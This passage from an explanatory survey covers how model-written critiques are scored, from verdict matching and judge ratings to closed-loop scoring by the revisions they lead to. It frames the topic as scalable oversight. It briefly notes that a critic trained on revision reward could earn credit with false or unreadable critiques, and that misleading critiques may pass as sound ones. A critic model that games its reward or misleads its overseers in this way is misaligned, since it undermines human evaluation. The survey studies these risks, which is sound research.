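# Scoring Critiques by Whether They Lead to Correct Revisions

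## What a critique is for and why its quality is hard to measure

In research on language models, a critique is a written assessment of what is right or wrong with an answer, often with suggestions for fixing it. A critic is a model that writes critiques, whether of its own work, another model's, or a person's. The text it critiques is called the initial answer. Many critiques include a verdict, which is a judgement that the initial answer is correct or incorrect. A reviser is a model that rewrites the initial answer after reading the critique. Papers also call it the refiner, actor, editor or generator, and the same model can be both critic and reviser. A checker then determines whether the rewritten answer is right, or at least better. The checker can be an answer key, a test suite for code, another model acting as judge, or a person.

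Comparing two critics, or training a better one, requires scoring critiques. One way is to judge the critique itself. The other is to give the critique to a reviser and check whether the revision is correct.

### What critiques are for

Much of the interest in model-written critiques comes from a problem that AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, which is how people can give a model useful feedback on work they cannot easily evaluate. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their output, so if the people judging a long program or a factual essay miss its faults, training may favour answers that look good but are wrong in ways people tend to overlook. A critic might help, because confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it.

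Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques, mostly of short summaries that covered one aspect of a story or article. They then asked paid labelers to list as many faults in a summary as they could find. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt or edit any of them. The assisted labelers found about 50% more faults.

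A longer list of faults is not necessarily better, since people shown eight critiques might simply accept bad ones. So Saunders and colleagues also had writers produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and describe it. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques, with an error of about five points on each figure. The share of critiques that the summary's own writer accepted as valid barely changed (73% without help, 71% with it). This is decent evidence that the critiques did some good, though on a task people could already do without much trouble. The researchers call it a proof of concept.

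The practical need has grown since then. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding models produce more code than people can review carefully, and that an automated reviewer now checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI and comments on some of them. Code authors change the code in response to 52.7% of its comments. But model assistance does not always improve human judgement. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall advantage for two simple ways of helping people assess a model's answers. It therefore matters which critics are good, but this is hard to establish.

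### Why a critique has no answer key

A mathematics problem normally has one right answer that a program can compare with a model's answer, but a critique has no such reference. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores critiques by the corrections they lead to, includes a problem that illustrates this difficulty.

Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, and Shawn takes 24. How many lawns can the three mow together in two hours? The initial answer calculates each man's output separately and counts only whole lawns. In 120 minutes, Dennis mows 120/48 = 2.5 lawns, which is rounded down to 2. Edward also gets 2. Shawn mows 120/24 = 5, for a total of 9.

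The right answer is 10. The men are working together, so the two half-lawns add up to a whole one. Put in terms of rates, the three of them mow

1/48 + 1/48 + 1/24 = 4/48 = 1/12 of a lawn per minute,

which over 120 minutes makes 10 lawns.

Here are two critiques of the initial answer, both invented for illustration. The first goes:

> The solution is incorrect. Dennis and Edward each complete two and a half lawns in the time, but the solution discards both halves. They are working together, so the halves count towards the shared total.

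And the second:

> The solution is incorrect. At 24 minutes a lawn, Shawn can mow only four lawns in two hours, not five, so the total is too high.

Both critiques correctly judge 9 to be the wrong answer. A reviser that acts on the first critique restores the halves and gets 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 10, but one that acts on the second changes the only figure that was already correct and gets 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, which is further from the right answer than 9 was. Any score that depends on the verdict alone must rate the two critiques equally. Real critics do make this kind of mistake. Tang and colleagues listed ways a critique can fail, for graduate students to use in judging real critiques, and included the case where the critic rightly rejects a solution but misses its true error.

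One possible fix is to write down the error in advance and check whether the critique names it. This could nearly work for the lawn problem, which has one clear slip, but good critiques of it could still differ. One might object to the rounding, another might advise adding the three rates before multiplying by the time, and a third might point out that the question asks what the men achieve together. A vague critique ("look again at the fractions") could also be enough for a capable reviser, though perhaps not for a weak one. Even with a list of errors, somebody has to decide how much credit each of these critiques deserves. A summary or an essay may have a dozen faults of varying seriousness, and no agreed list of them to begin with.

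The planted flaws in the 2022 OpenAI study were a partial answer key of this sort. Researchers could use them to check whether a labeler had found one particular fault, but not to score the other faults that labelers found, some of which were valid. Saunders and colleagues got closer to a full key on a few artificial tasks by narrowing what a critique could be. In one task, a model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, and a critique only had to name a clause that the proposed values failed to satisfy, which a short program can check. But a critique this narrow is something like an answer itself, and it keeps little of what makes free-form criticism useful.

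That leaves asking people which critique is better. When Saunders and colleagues did this for critiques of summaries, labelers agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about which of two summaries was better. This raises some doubt about oversight by critique, which relies on critiques being easier to judge than the work they discuss. But the result comes from a single task, where the summaries, like the critiques, had no objective standard. Saunders and colleagues also point to a worse possibility, that readers may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a sound critique of a poor one.

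### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

Many tasks have a reliable way to check answers but not critiques. In the lawn problem, for example, everyone can see that 10 is right and 8 is wrong, but nobody can write down the correct critique. This suggests scoring a critique indirectly, by checking the answer that a reviser produces with its help.

Tang and colleagues call this closed-loop evaluation and the older practice open-loop evaluation. Open-loop evaluation scores a critique on its verdict or text, without any revision, while closed-loop evaluation scores it on the checked quality of the revision made with it. In the mowing example, both invented critiques get full marks under open-loop scoring based on verdicts. Under closed-loop scoring, the first gets full marks and the second gets none, provided that the reviser does what the critique suggests. However, a good reviser might ignore the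 second critique's bad advice, solve the problem afresh and get 10 anyway, which would give that critique undeserved credit.

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems such as heaters and aircraft in a desired state. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online companion to a textbook on feedback systems, defines a system as closed-loop when its parts influence each other in a cycle, and as open-loop when something breaks the cycle. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it runs for its set hours however warm the house gets. Adding a thermostat closes the loop, because the boiler then responds to the temperature of the house it is heating.

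The analogy is loose. In a benchmark, the result of the revision determines the critic's score but does not change what the critic writes next. The feedback loop closes only when someone uses the score to train the critic.

### Revision as a test of critiques before 2024

The idea of judging a critique by its effect on the answer is older than these names. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues used revision as a second check on their critics, alongside human ratings. In one of their examples, a story ends by thanking "king Steve" of Minecraft, but the initial answer described the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

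Such an improvement does not prove that the critique caused it, since a model told to try again may improve its answer without any criticism. The researchers therefore compared two ways of having the model revise its answer. In "conditional refinement" the model saw the question, its answer and a critique. In "direct refinement" it saw only the question and its answer. They measured how often each kind of revision was better than the original.

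Both procedures helped large models but did little for small ones. Revisions made with a critique appeared to beat direct revisions, but only when the model first wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. That selection takes extra computation. Direct revision was more competitive, and possibly better, when it was given a similar amount of computation to make eight attempts and pick the best. Saunders and colleagues describe the data as somewhat noisy. The evidence suggests that good critiques helped a reviser somewhat, but it is far from clear that they justified the extra computation. The same model also wrote the answer, the critique and the revision, so the experiment could not show how well a critic would help a different reviser.

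In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) separated the two roles and also used the outcome of the revision to train the critic. Their critic was a small model with 770 million parameters. Their reviser was GPT-3, a model more than 200 times as large, which they could use only through OpenAI's interface and did not train. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. In each round, the critic read a problem and an initial answer and wrote a critique, GPT-3 used the critique to revise the answer, and a formula compared the revision with a reference answer. The closer the match, the higher the critic's reward. Akyürek and colleagues also evaluated the finished critic by final task performance, because several different critiques may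 lead to the same correct answer.

The clearest figures come from the simplest task, alphabetizing a list of words. All the revisions began from the same initial lists.

| What GPT-3 received before revising | Lists exactly right afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the initial lists, unrevised) | 63.7% |
| The fixed instruction "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| Critiques from the critic trained only by imitation | 38.9% |
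| Critiques from the critic trained on revision results | 66.1% |
| Reference critiques | 75.9% |

With the imitation-trained critic, the share of correct lists fell from 63.7% to 38.9%, so its critiques must have led GPT-3 to spoil well over a third of the lists that had been right. Akyürek and colleagues attribute this to the example critiques, which described errors that a program had inserted rather than the errors that GPT-3 tends to make. Training the critic on the results of revision undid the harm, but on this task it did not put the critic noticeably ahead of a fixed three-word instruction. The reference critiques show that a better critic was possible.

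The gain was more convincing on a second task, correcting plans for everyday activities. The revisions were scored by word overlap with the reference plan, with 100 being a perfect match. They scored 15.8 with the fixed instruction, 19.4 with the imitation-trained critic, 22.1 with the critic trained on revision results, and 40.7 with human critiques. The models were weak by later standards, and word overlap is a crude way to check a plan, but later work still uses the design. For example, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, reward a critic by how often a judge model prefers the revised answer to the initial one.

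The reward in RL4F depended only on GPT-3's revised output, so a critique could be false or even unreadable and still earn a high reward if it helped GPT-3 do better. Akyürek and colleagues saw little sign of their critic drifting away from ordinary language, but they built in no safeguard against this and left measuring it to future work.

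## Open-loop scoring by verdict or by rating the text

Open-loop methods differ in how much of the critique they use. The one that takes the least work uses only the verdict. Others use the critic's numerical score for the answer, or have a model or a person assess the text of the critique.

### Matching the verdict to the truth

A verdict benchmark needs both right and wrong initial answers, each labeled as such. The critic reads a question and an answer, writes its critique and gives a verdict. A program then compares the verdict with the label, and nobody reads the rest of the critique.

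*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, called CriticBench. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a separate benchmark with the same name. It has about 3,800 answers from eight models to questions in mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, code and algorithmic tasks. A right final answer can rest on bad reasoning, so after comparing each answer with the key, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 look for flawed reasoning. They settled disagreements by hand.

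The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels. But if nine answers in ten are right, a critic that approves everything is 90% accurate. Lin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which treats wrong answers as the thing to detect:

precision = wrong answers called wrong / all answers called wrong

recall = wrong answers called wrong / all wrong answers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

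A critic that approves everything now scores zero, but one that rejects everything scores about 68%. In this benchmark 51.63% of the answers are wrong, so its precision is 0.5163 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.5163 / 1.5163. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss as their baseline, which would score about 51%.

*ProcessBench* (2024) avoids this by combining a critic's accuracy on wrong answers with its accuracy on right answers in the same way. A critic that rejects everything has zero accuracy on right answers, so it scores zero overall. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses the same measure.

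*ProcessBench* also requires the critic to name the first wrong step, which is harder to guess than one of two verdicts. But a single step can contain several claims. The initial answer to the lawn problem works out all three men's totals in one step, so a critic that blamed Shawn's figure would still name the right step. In one real case from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the critic picked the same step as the human annotators but misunderstood the graph theory, and its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. *MR-GSM8K* (2023) therefore also asks for an explanation of the first error and compares it with one from a human annotator. This is a fairer test of the critique, but it requires judging text, which verdict matching avoids.

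A model's verdict may not agree with the text of its critique. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this consistency separately from the verdict's accuracy. In seven of eight settings, models were more consistent when they gave the verdict before the critique. Consistency doesn't make the critique good, since a model can simply write a critique that justifies the verdict it has already given. A model may also score well on verdicts without writing a critique. Of the ten models that Lin and colleagues tested both ways without worked examples, seven had a higher F1 score when they gave only a verdict than when they also wrote an analysis.

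### Comparing the critic's score with human scores

Many answers, such as translations and summaries, are not simply right or wrong, so a critic can give them a quality score instead of a verdict. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has critics score answers to nine kinds of task and compares their scores with human scores of the same answers.

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. This orders the answers by the critic's scores and again by the human scores, and measures how similar the two orders are. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When there are no ties, the formula is

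ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. Suppose people give four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of ten, and a critic gives them 6, 7, 9 and 8. The critic has swapped the top two, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. It also gave the worst answer a 6 where people gave it a 2, but this costs it nothing, because only the order matters.

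The more serious weakness, which verdicts share, is that a critic that found the real fault and one that reported a nonexistent fault may give the answer the same score.

### Having a judge model rate the critique

Lan and colleagues assess the text itself by having GPT-4 read the critique alongside a reference critique, explain its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 10. The reference critique counts as an 8, which anchors the scale. GPT-4 drafted the references, and human experts then corrected them.

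Lan and colleagues checked several judges by having human experts rate some of the same critiques. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in rank order, GPT-4 scored 66 with the reference critiques and 47 without them, while people averaged 79. Weaker judges did badly either way (GPT-3.5 scored only 17 with references). GPT-4 therefore needs references to judge fairly well, but human-checked references are expensive. Using GPT-4 both to draft the references and to judge may also favour critics that write like GPT-4.

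It makes sense that references help, because to decide whether a critique is right, a judge without a reference has to work out what is wrong with the answer, which was the critic's task. A judge that shares the critic's blind spots may accept a mistaken critique.

Another option is to show the judge two critiques and ask which is better. This avoids the need for a fixed scale, but models tend to favour text in a certain position in the prompt. When Lan and colleagues have critics compare two answers, they run every pair in both orders and give credit only if the critic picks the better answer both times. The same precaution would work for comparing critiques.

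Newer judge models still have this difficulty. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written peer reviews of scientific papers, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's judgments with those of 15 senior researchers. The model and the researchers agreed 78% of the time on whether a criticism was valid. Their ratings of how severe the flaw was never differed by more than one point, but their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.33 (1 would be perfect). The model seems better at judging whether a criticism is valid than how severe the flaw is.

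### Checking a critique claim by claim

A single rating from a judge gives little idea of where it came from. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, replace it with many small yes-or-no questions. Their method, MetaCritique, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the initial answer.
2. It splits both the reference critique and the critique under test into the smallest statements that make sense on their own.
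3. It decides whether each statement in the critique under test is true. The share of true statements is the critique's precision.
4. It decides whether the critique under test states or implies each statement in the reference critique. The share it covers is the critique's recall.
5. The F1 score combines precision and recall by the formula above.

In the lawn problem, suppose the first invented critique is the reference. It contains four statements: the solution is wrong, Dennis and Edward each complete two and a half lawns, the solution discards the halves, and the halves count towards the total. The second critique contains roughly three: the solution is wrong, Shawn can mow only four lawns, and the total is too high. Only one of these is true, so the critique's precision is 1/3. It covers one of the four reference statements, so its recall is 1/4. Verdict matching scored the two critiques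 equally, but the second has an F1 score of 2/7, or about 0.29, and the first has a score of 1.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 300 critiques. For critiques written by models, its F1 scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with scores based on human judgement, compared with 0.38 for single ratings by GPT-4. But the annotators marked statements that GPT-4 had extracted, compared them with references that GPT-4 had written, and had their marks converted into scores with the same F1 formula. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 marks individual statements much as people do, but weaker evidence that the F1 score measures how good a critique is. The comparison is also a little unfair to the single ratings, which were not meant to estimate an F1 score.

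One reason to doubt this scoring is that it gives every statement the same weight. The human-written critiques in the study had about three statements each, compared with eight for the models. They had the highest precision of any group (83%), but a lower F1 score than GPT-3.5 because they covered less. A critique that names only the decisive error scores lower on recall, even though that error may be all a reviser needs to know. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) addresses part of this by attaching a severity to each flaw and having GPT-4 sort the criticisms into seven quality categories. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that recall is a poor fit for creative tasks, where many different critiques may be good and no reference could include them all.

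The critic could instead supply its own evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim with a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction. The critique is valid if a verifier with a limited budget upholds it. This removes the need for a reference critique, much as the logical formula task of 2022 did. Upholding a critique establishes that the fault is real, but a person or model fixing the answer may need to know more.

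### Human ratings and planted bugs

People can rate critiques too, but they first need to decide what they are rating. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe two critiques of the same program where it isn't obvious which should score higher. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other makes no mistakes but mentions only two quibbles.

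They dealt with this by asking about each quality separately. At OpenAI, they were training a code critic called CriticGPT, and they hired contractors with programming experience to test it. A contractor took a program written by ChatGPT, added a subtle bug and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, the contractor also had to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts.

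Contractors then saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique:

- pointed out the planted bug
- missed any other clear and severe problem
- contained a nitpick
- contained a made-up problem
- was concise
- was good overall, relative to the others

McAleese and colleagues turned the ratings into preferences between pairs of critiques and summarised these as Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If two critics have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a contractor prefers the first is

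1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a critic that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time.

The planted bugs made the ratings more reliable. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about any other question. They also agreed more about which critique was better overall when they had a description of a known bug. They often disagreed on poorly rated programs from ordinary use, where they had no such description.

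In these ratings, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on programs with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. But planted bugs differ from natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues found that training on planted bugs led the critic to leave out kinds of error that were rarer among them. A score based on planted bugs would not show these omissions.

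Critics that made more claims were more likely to find the planted bug, but also more likely to report bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that could produce longer critiques with more false alarms or shorter ones with fewer, but they did not know which balance between real bugs and false alarms would help people most. A rating form can measure both, but it does not determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each real bug found.

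McAleese and colleagues ran one test that came closer to measuring usefulness. Contractors saw two programs for a hard competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each, and had to pick the one that passed. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect that these bugs were too hard for the critic, an early version of CriticGPT, so the result doesn't show that its other critiques were useless. Still, a critic that people rate highly on one set of programs may not help them judge a different set.

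Some questions have no tests or answer key. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) has people rate critiques of arguments separately for correctness, clarity and centrality (how much the critique bears on the main point). Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. A rater who can't tell whether a claim is true enters a probability, so a wholly uncertain critique gets 0.5. Under this rubric, a critique can be entirely correct and still poor if it attacks something that hardly matters.

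### How often a right verdict comes with a poor critique

Verdicts therefore seem to be an unreliable guide to the quality of a critique. Tang and colleagues tried to measure how unreliable with a human audit. They took problems and initial answers from the part of CriticBench drawn from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, write an analysis and a verdict for each answer. Graduate students in science and engineering then judged each critique good or poor after studying it alongside the problem, the correct solution and the initial answer.

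| | Good critique | Poor critique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 55.3% | 26.0% | 81.3% |
| Verdict wrong | 14.6% | 4.1% | 18.7% |
| Total | 69.9% | 30.1% | 100% |

Verdict matching would pass every critique in the top row, and 32% of those (26.0/81.3) were poor. It would pass 86% of all poor critiques (26.0/30.1), because their verdicts were right. Tang and colleagues write in their introduction that "about 30% of low-quality critiques" get classified as high quality, but the figure from their own table is 86%. About 30% is the share of all critiques that were poor.

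The 86% is less reliable than the 32% because of how the raters defined a poor critique. When the verdict was correct, they rated a critique poor if it missed the true error in an incorrect answer or claimed to find an error in a correct one. When the verdict was wrong, they rated it poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that rejects a correct answer and argues for a nonexistent error therefore counts as good, because its analysis and verdict agree. This produces the odd result that 78% of critiques with a wrong verdict were rated good, compared with 68% of those with a correct verdict.

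Counting every critique with a wrong verdict as poor seems more natural. The share of poor critiques then rises to 26.0 + 18.7 = 44.7%, and 58% of them (26.0/44.7) have a right verdict, down from 86%. The 32% stays the same because it depends only on the top row.

The sample was also small. Tang and colleagues say they used 100 problems, but 100 critiques would give whole percentages, and some of the reported ones are not whole. The figures fit 123 critiques, split into 68, 32, 18 and 5. If so, the 32% is 32 critiques out of 100, and chance alone could easily have moved it by nine points in either direction. All the critiques came from one model and concerned one kind of problem.

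Other evidence suggests that the rate varies a lot. *Critique to Verify* (2025) generated critiques with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and kept only those with a right verdict. People checked 30 critiques from each of two versions of the data and found 20% and 23% of them to be poor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined whether models that judge debates do the work needed to justify their verdicts. Reviewers attributed 30–75% of a weak judge's correct rejections to luck, depending on the debate format, but a stronger judge had done the work behind essentially every correct verdict. So right verdicts may be a better sign of sound reasoning in newer critics than in the model that Tang and colleagues audited.

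Tang and colleagues use the audit to argue for closed-loop scoring. The audit shows that verdicts were a poor substitute for human judgement of these critiques, but not that closed-loop scores would have matched that judgement any better. To show that, they would have needed to give the same critiques to a reviser, check the revisions and compare the results with the raters' decisions. Instead, they offer a few examples where correction separates good critiques from bad.

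### What verdicts are still good for

A verdict is enough to decide whether to revise an answer. In Lin and colleagues' tests, revising every answer lowered the models' average accuracy from 48.4% to 46.5%, while revising only the wrong ones raised it to 55.1%. Some of that gain is automatic, because revising a wrong answer can't lower accuracy. But a critic with reliable verdicts could provide much of it, even if its explanations were poor.

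Verdicts are also useful for scoring critiques of correct answers. There is nothing to fix in a correct answer, so a successful revision may only mean that the reviser left it alone. If the critic reported an imaginary error and the reviser ignored it, a closed-loop score would give the critique full marks, whereas scoring the verdict would penalize it.

Once the initial answers have labels, a program can score any number of critiques by their verdicts, without a judge model, a reviser or a human rater. *Critique to Verify* used verdicts this way to filter its training data before anyone checked the text of the critiques.

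## Closed-loop scoring step by step

A closed-loop score takes five steps:

1. Choose a problem and an initial answer to it.
2. Give both to the critic, which writes a critique without seeing the correct answer.
3. Give the problem, the initial answer and the critique to the reviser, which writes a new answer.
4. Have the checker mark the new answer, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
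5. Repeat this for many problems and average the marks.

Each step involves choices that affect how to interpret the average. For the first step, Tang and colleagues collected answers from a pool of mostly open models of very different sizes. They dropped every question that all the models got right, and balanced the rest so that about half of the initial answers were right. When several models got a question wrong, they used the strongest model's answer, because its working usually gives a critic more to examine. For right answers, they preferred weaker models, whose working often contains flaws. The score therefore measures how well a critic does on this mixture, which may be quite unlike the answers it would critique in ordinary use.

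The last step can also hide damage, because the average combines it with repairs. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for computer programs. On one set of competition problems, 7.88% of the initial programs were right, and 11.76% were right after one round of critique and revision. They report that 4.73% of programs went from wrong to right and 0.85% from right to wrong. Since 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76, these must be shares of all the programs. The fix rate, the share of wrong answers that become right, is therefore 4.73/92.12, or about 5%. The break rate, the share of right answers that become wrong, is 0.85/7.88, or about 11%, which is easy to miss in a figure of 0.85%.

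### The formulas

Tang and colleagues define a critic's score as the expected correctness of its correction. In slightly simplified notation:

score = E[R(y)], with (c, y) ~ P(x, s, I)

Here x is a problem, s is the initial answer, P is the critic and I is the instruction given to the critic. The critic produces a critique c and a revised answer y. R(y) is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over problems.

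The same model writes the critique and the correction in a single output, so the reviser changes with the critic. The critic is instructed to check the initial answer step by step and stop at the first error. If it finds one, it copies the steps before the error, corrects the faulty step and continues to a new final answer. If it finds none, it repeats the original answer. A critic that approves a wrong answer therefore leaves it uncorrected, and one that rejects a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one.

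Xie and colleagues use a separate model as the reviser. In the same notation, with Q for the critic and π for the reviser, their formula is:

score = E[R(y)], with c ~ Q(x, s) and then y ~ π(x, s, c)

The chance that this procedure produces a particular revision y is

P(y | x, s) = Σ_c Q(c | x, s) × π(y | x, s, c).

This formula multiplies the chance that the critic writes a given critique by the chance that the reviser responds to it with y, and adds up the results over all possible critiques. Replacing the critic changes only the first factor. In Tang and colleagues' formula, one model supplies both factors, so a critic may score higher either because it writes better critiques or because it is better at solving the problems.

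The fixed-reviser form is the older of the two, since Akyürek and colleagues already used it in 2023. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, use it too, and also try a version that subtracts the correctness of the initial answer:

R(y) − R(s)

Subtracting the initial answer's correctness from the revised answer's gives 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, −1 when a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 when correctness doesn't change. If all the critics get the same initial answers, the subtraction lowers every critic's average by the same amount, so it cannot change their ranking.

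Either procedure can run for several rounds. If a is the share of right answers before a round, f is the fix rate and b is the break rate, then the share afterwards is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

In one simulation by Xie and colleagues, 10% of answers start out right, and each round fixes 30% of the wrong answers and breaks 10% of the right ones. After one round 36% are right, after two 52%, and the share approaches 75%, where fixes and breaks cancel out. In practice the rates seem to get worse in later rounds. With their trained critic's first-round rates, the formula predicts 15.0% right after two rounds and 17.8% after three, but they measured 14.2% and 15.2%, probably because the remaining unsolved problems are harder.

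### Who should revise

If the critic also writes the revision, the score measures how well one model can find and fix errors in an answer. A model needs this ability when it works alone, such as when it checks its own solution before submitting it. The score is a weaker measure of whether anyone else could use the critiques. A critic might write only that the third step is wrong and then correct it, while another reviser would not know what to change.

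If the model that wrote the initial answer also revises it, the score measures whether the critique helps the model that made the mistake. In code review, too, the programmer who receives the comments usually makes the changes. Yu and colleagues had several Llama models revise their own answers. They found that larger and more capable models gained more from critiques, mainly, they think, because those models better understood what the critiques asked for. Two critics are therefore comparable only if they critique answers by the same models.

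If one common reviser handles every critic's critiques, the score measures how useful each critic is to that reviser. This is the cleanest way to compare critics if they also get the same initial answers. The common reviser can also be the author of those answers, as in the experiments of Xie and colleagues and of Xi and colleagues, where one model wrote and revised all the initial answers.

The ranking may still depend on which common reviser the researchers choose. Xie and colleagues tested three critics with two revisers on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. Each figure is the share of programs that passed all their tests.

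| Critic | Qwen2.5-Coder revises | GPT-4o revises |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial programs) | 30.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 34.8% |
| Critic trained by Xie and colleagues | 33.2% | 33.4% |

Switching from the reviser the trained critic had trained with to GPT-4o reversed the order of the three critics, moving the trained critic from first to last. This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because no two critics differ by more than two points with either reviser. Each reviser also worked on its own initial programs, so the programs being critiqued changed along with the reviser. On the competition problems, the trained critic came first with both revisers.

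Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, separated the critic's effect from the reviser's more carefully by changing one model at a time on 1,000 writing tasks. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 critic with a 32-billion-parameter one increased the improvement from revision by 0.09 points on a ten-point scale. Replacing the reviser in the same way, while the critique stayed the same, increased it by 0.31 points. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the increases were 0.15 points for the critic and 0.32 for the reviser.

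Larger revisers must produce better revisions partly because larger models write better regardless of the critique. But Kim and colleagues also had a judge model rate how fully each revision carried out the critique. Larger revisers raised this score by at least one point, while larger critics barely changed it or slightly lowered it.

One of their cases, the revision of a martial-arts story in which calligraphy is central, suggests why. The smaller critic asked for a few local changes, such as adding a former rival, and the reviser made most of them. The larger critic asked for a redesign that tied together the symbolism, the rival, the climax and the ending. A judge rated the larger critic's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser carried out only isolated pieces of it and was rated lower for following it (3.50 against 8.75). Kim and colleagues picked this case because it showed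 the mismatch, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are.

A weak reviser can thus waste a good critique. A strong one may fix the answer whatever the critique recommends, as with the bad advice about the lawn-mowing problem. Both problems make critics look more alike than they are. Xi and colleagues trained their reviser to follow critiques faithfully, which should make the score depend more on the critique. But such a reviser may also follow bad advice that an ordinary one would ignore. Reporting results for several revisers of different strengths seems safer than relying on any one.

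### Critique utility and its sampling error

A summary or a piece of dialogue has no answer key, so Yu and colleagues ask whether the revision is better than the initial answer. They define the critique utility of a critique c as the probability that a judge prefers a revision made with it:

CU(c) = P(y ≻ s), with y ~ π(x, s, c)

The symbol ≻ means "is better than, according to the judge". To estimate this probability, they have the reviser write M = 5 revisions and average their preference scores:

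CU(c) ≈ (1/M) × Σ PS(y_j, s)

The preference score PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 if it finds the two equally good and 0 if it prefers the initial answer. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, so a critique's five revisions get ten judgements. If three revisions win in both orders, one wins in one order and loses in the other, and one loses in both, the estimate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 0.7.

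A single number of this kind cannot separate harmless critiques from risky ones. *CriticGen* (2026) instead reports how many revisions improved the answer, left it unchanged or made it worse. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, 57% improved and 27% got worse. If an improved answer scores one point and an unchanged answer half a point, the average is about 0.65. The average would be the same if 30% improved, 70% stayed unchanged and none got worse.

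The larger problem is that five revisions are very few. If each revision either wins or loses, and the true probability of winning is p, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/M).

For p = 0.5 and M = 5, the standard error is √(0.25/5), or about 0.22. Ties would reduce it a little. Judging each pair in both orders mostly guards against the judge's bias and does little to reduce the standard error, since the ten judgements still concern only five revisions. A critique whose true utility is 0.5 will score 0.2 or less, or 0.8 or more, in 37.5% of cases.

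Comparing two critiques is harder still. Suppose one has a true utility of 0.7 and the other 0.5, and each gets five revisions. The better critique scores higher 64% of the time, the two tie 20% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 16% of the time. Getting the standard error for one critique down to 0.05 would take 100 revisions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that five may not be enough and that more would take a lot of compute. In training, Xie and colleagues use only one revision per critique, so each critique scores either 0 or 1.

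Critics are much easier to score than single critiques, because the errors average out over many problems. With one revision for each of *RealCritic*'s 2,093 problems, the standard error of a critic's overall score is at most √(0.25/2093), or 1.1 percentage points. On the smallest task, with 190 problems, the standard error can be as high as 3.6 points, so small differences between critics on one task could be due to chance.

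With n problems and M revisions of each, the variance of a critic's average is

B/n + W/(nM),

where B is how much true success rates vary from problem to problem and W is how much results vary between revisions of the same problem. More problems reduce both terms, but more revisions reduce only the second. Someone who can afford 1,000 revisions and wants to compare critics should therefore use 1,000 problems once each rather than 200 problems five times each. The same averaging may explain why Yu and colleagues could train on fewer critiques and revisions, down to one revision per critique, and get only slightly worse critics.

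### How checkers go wrong

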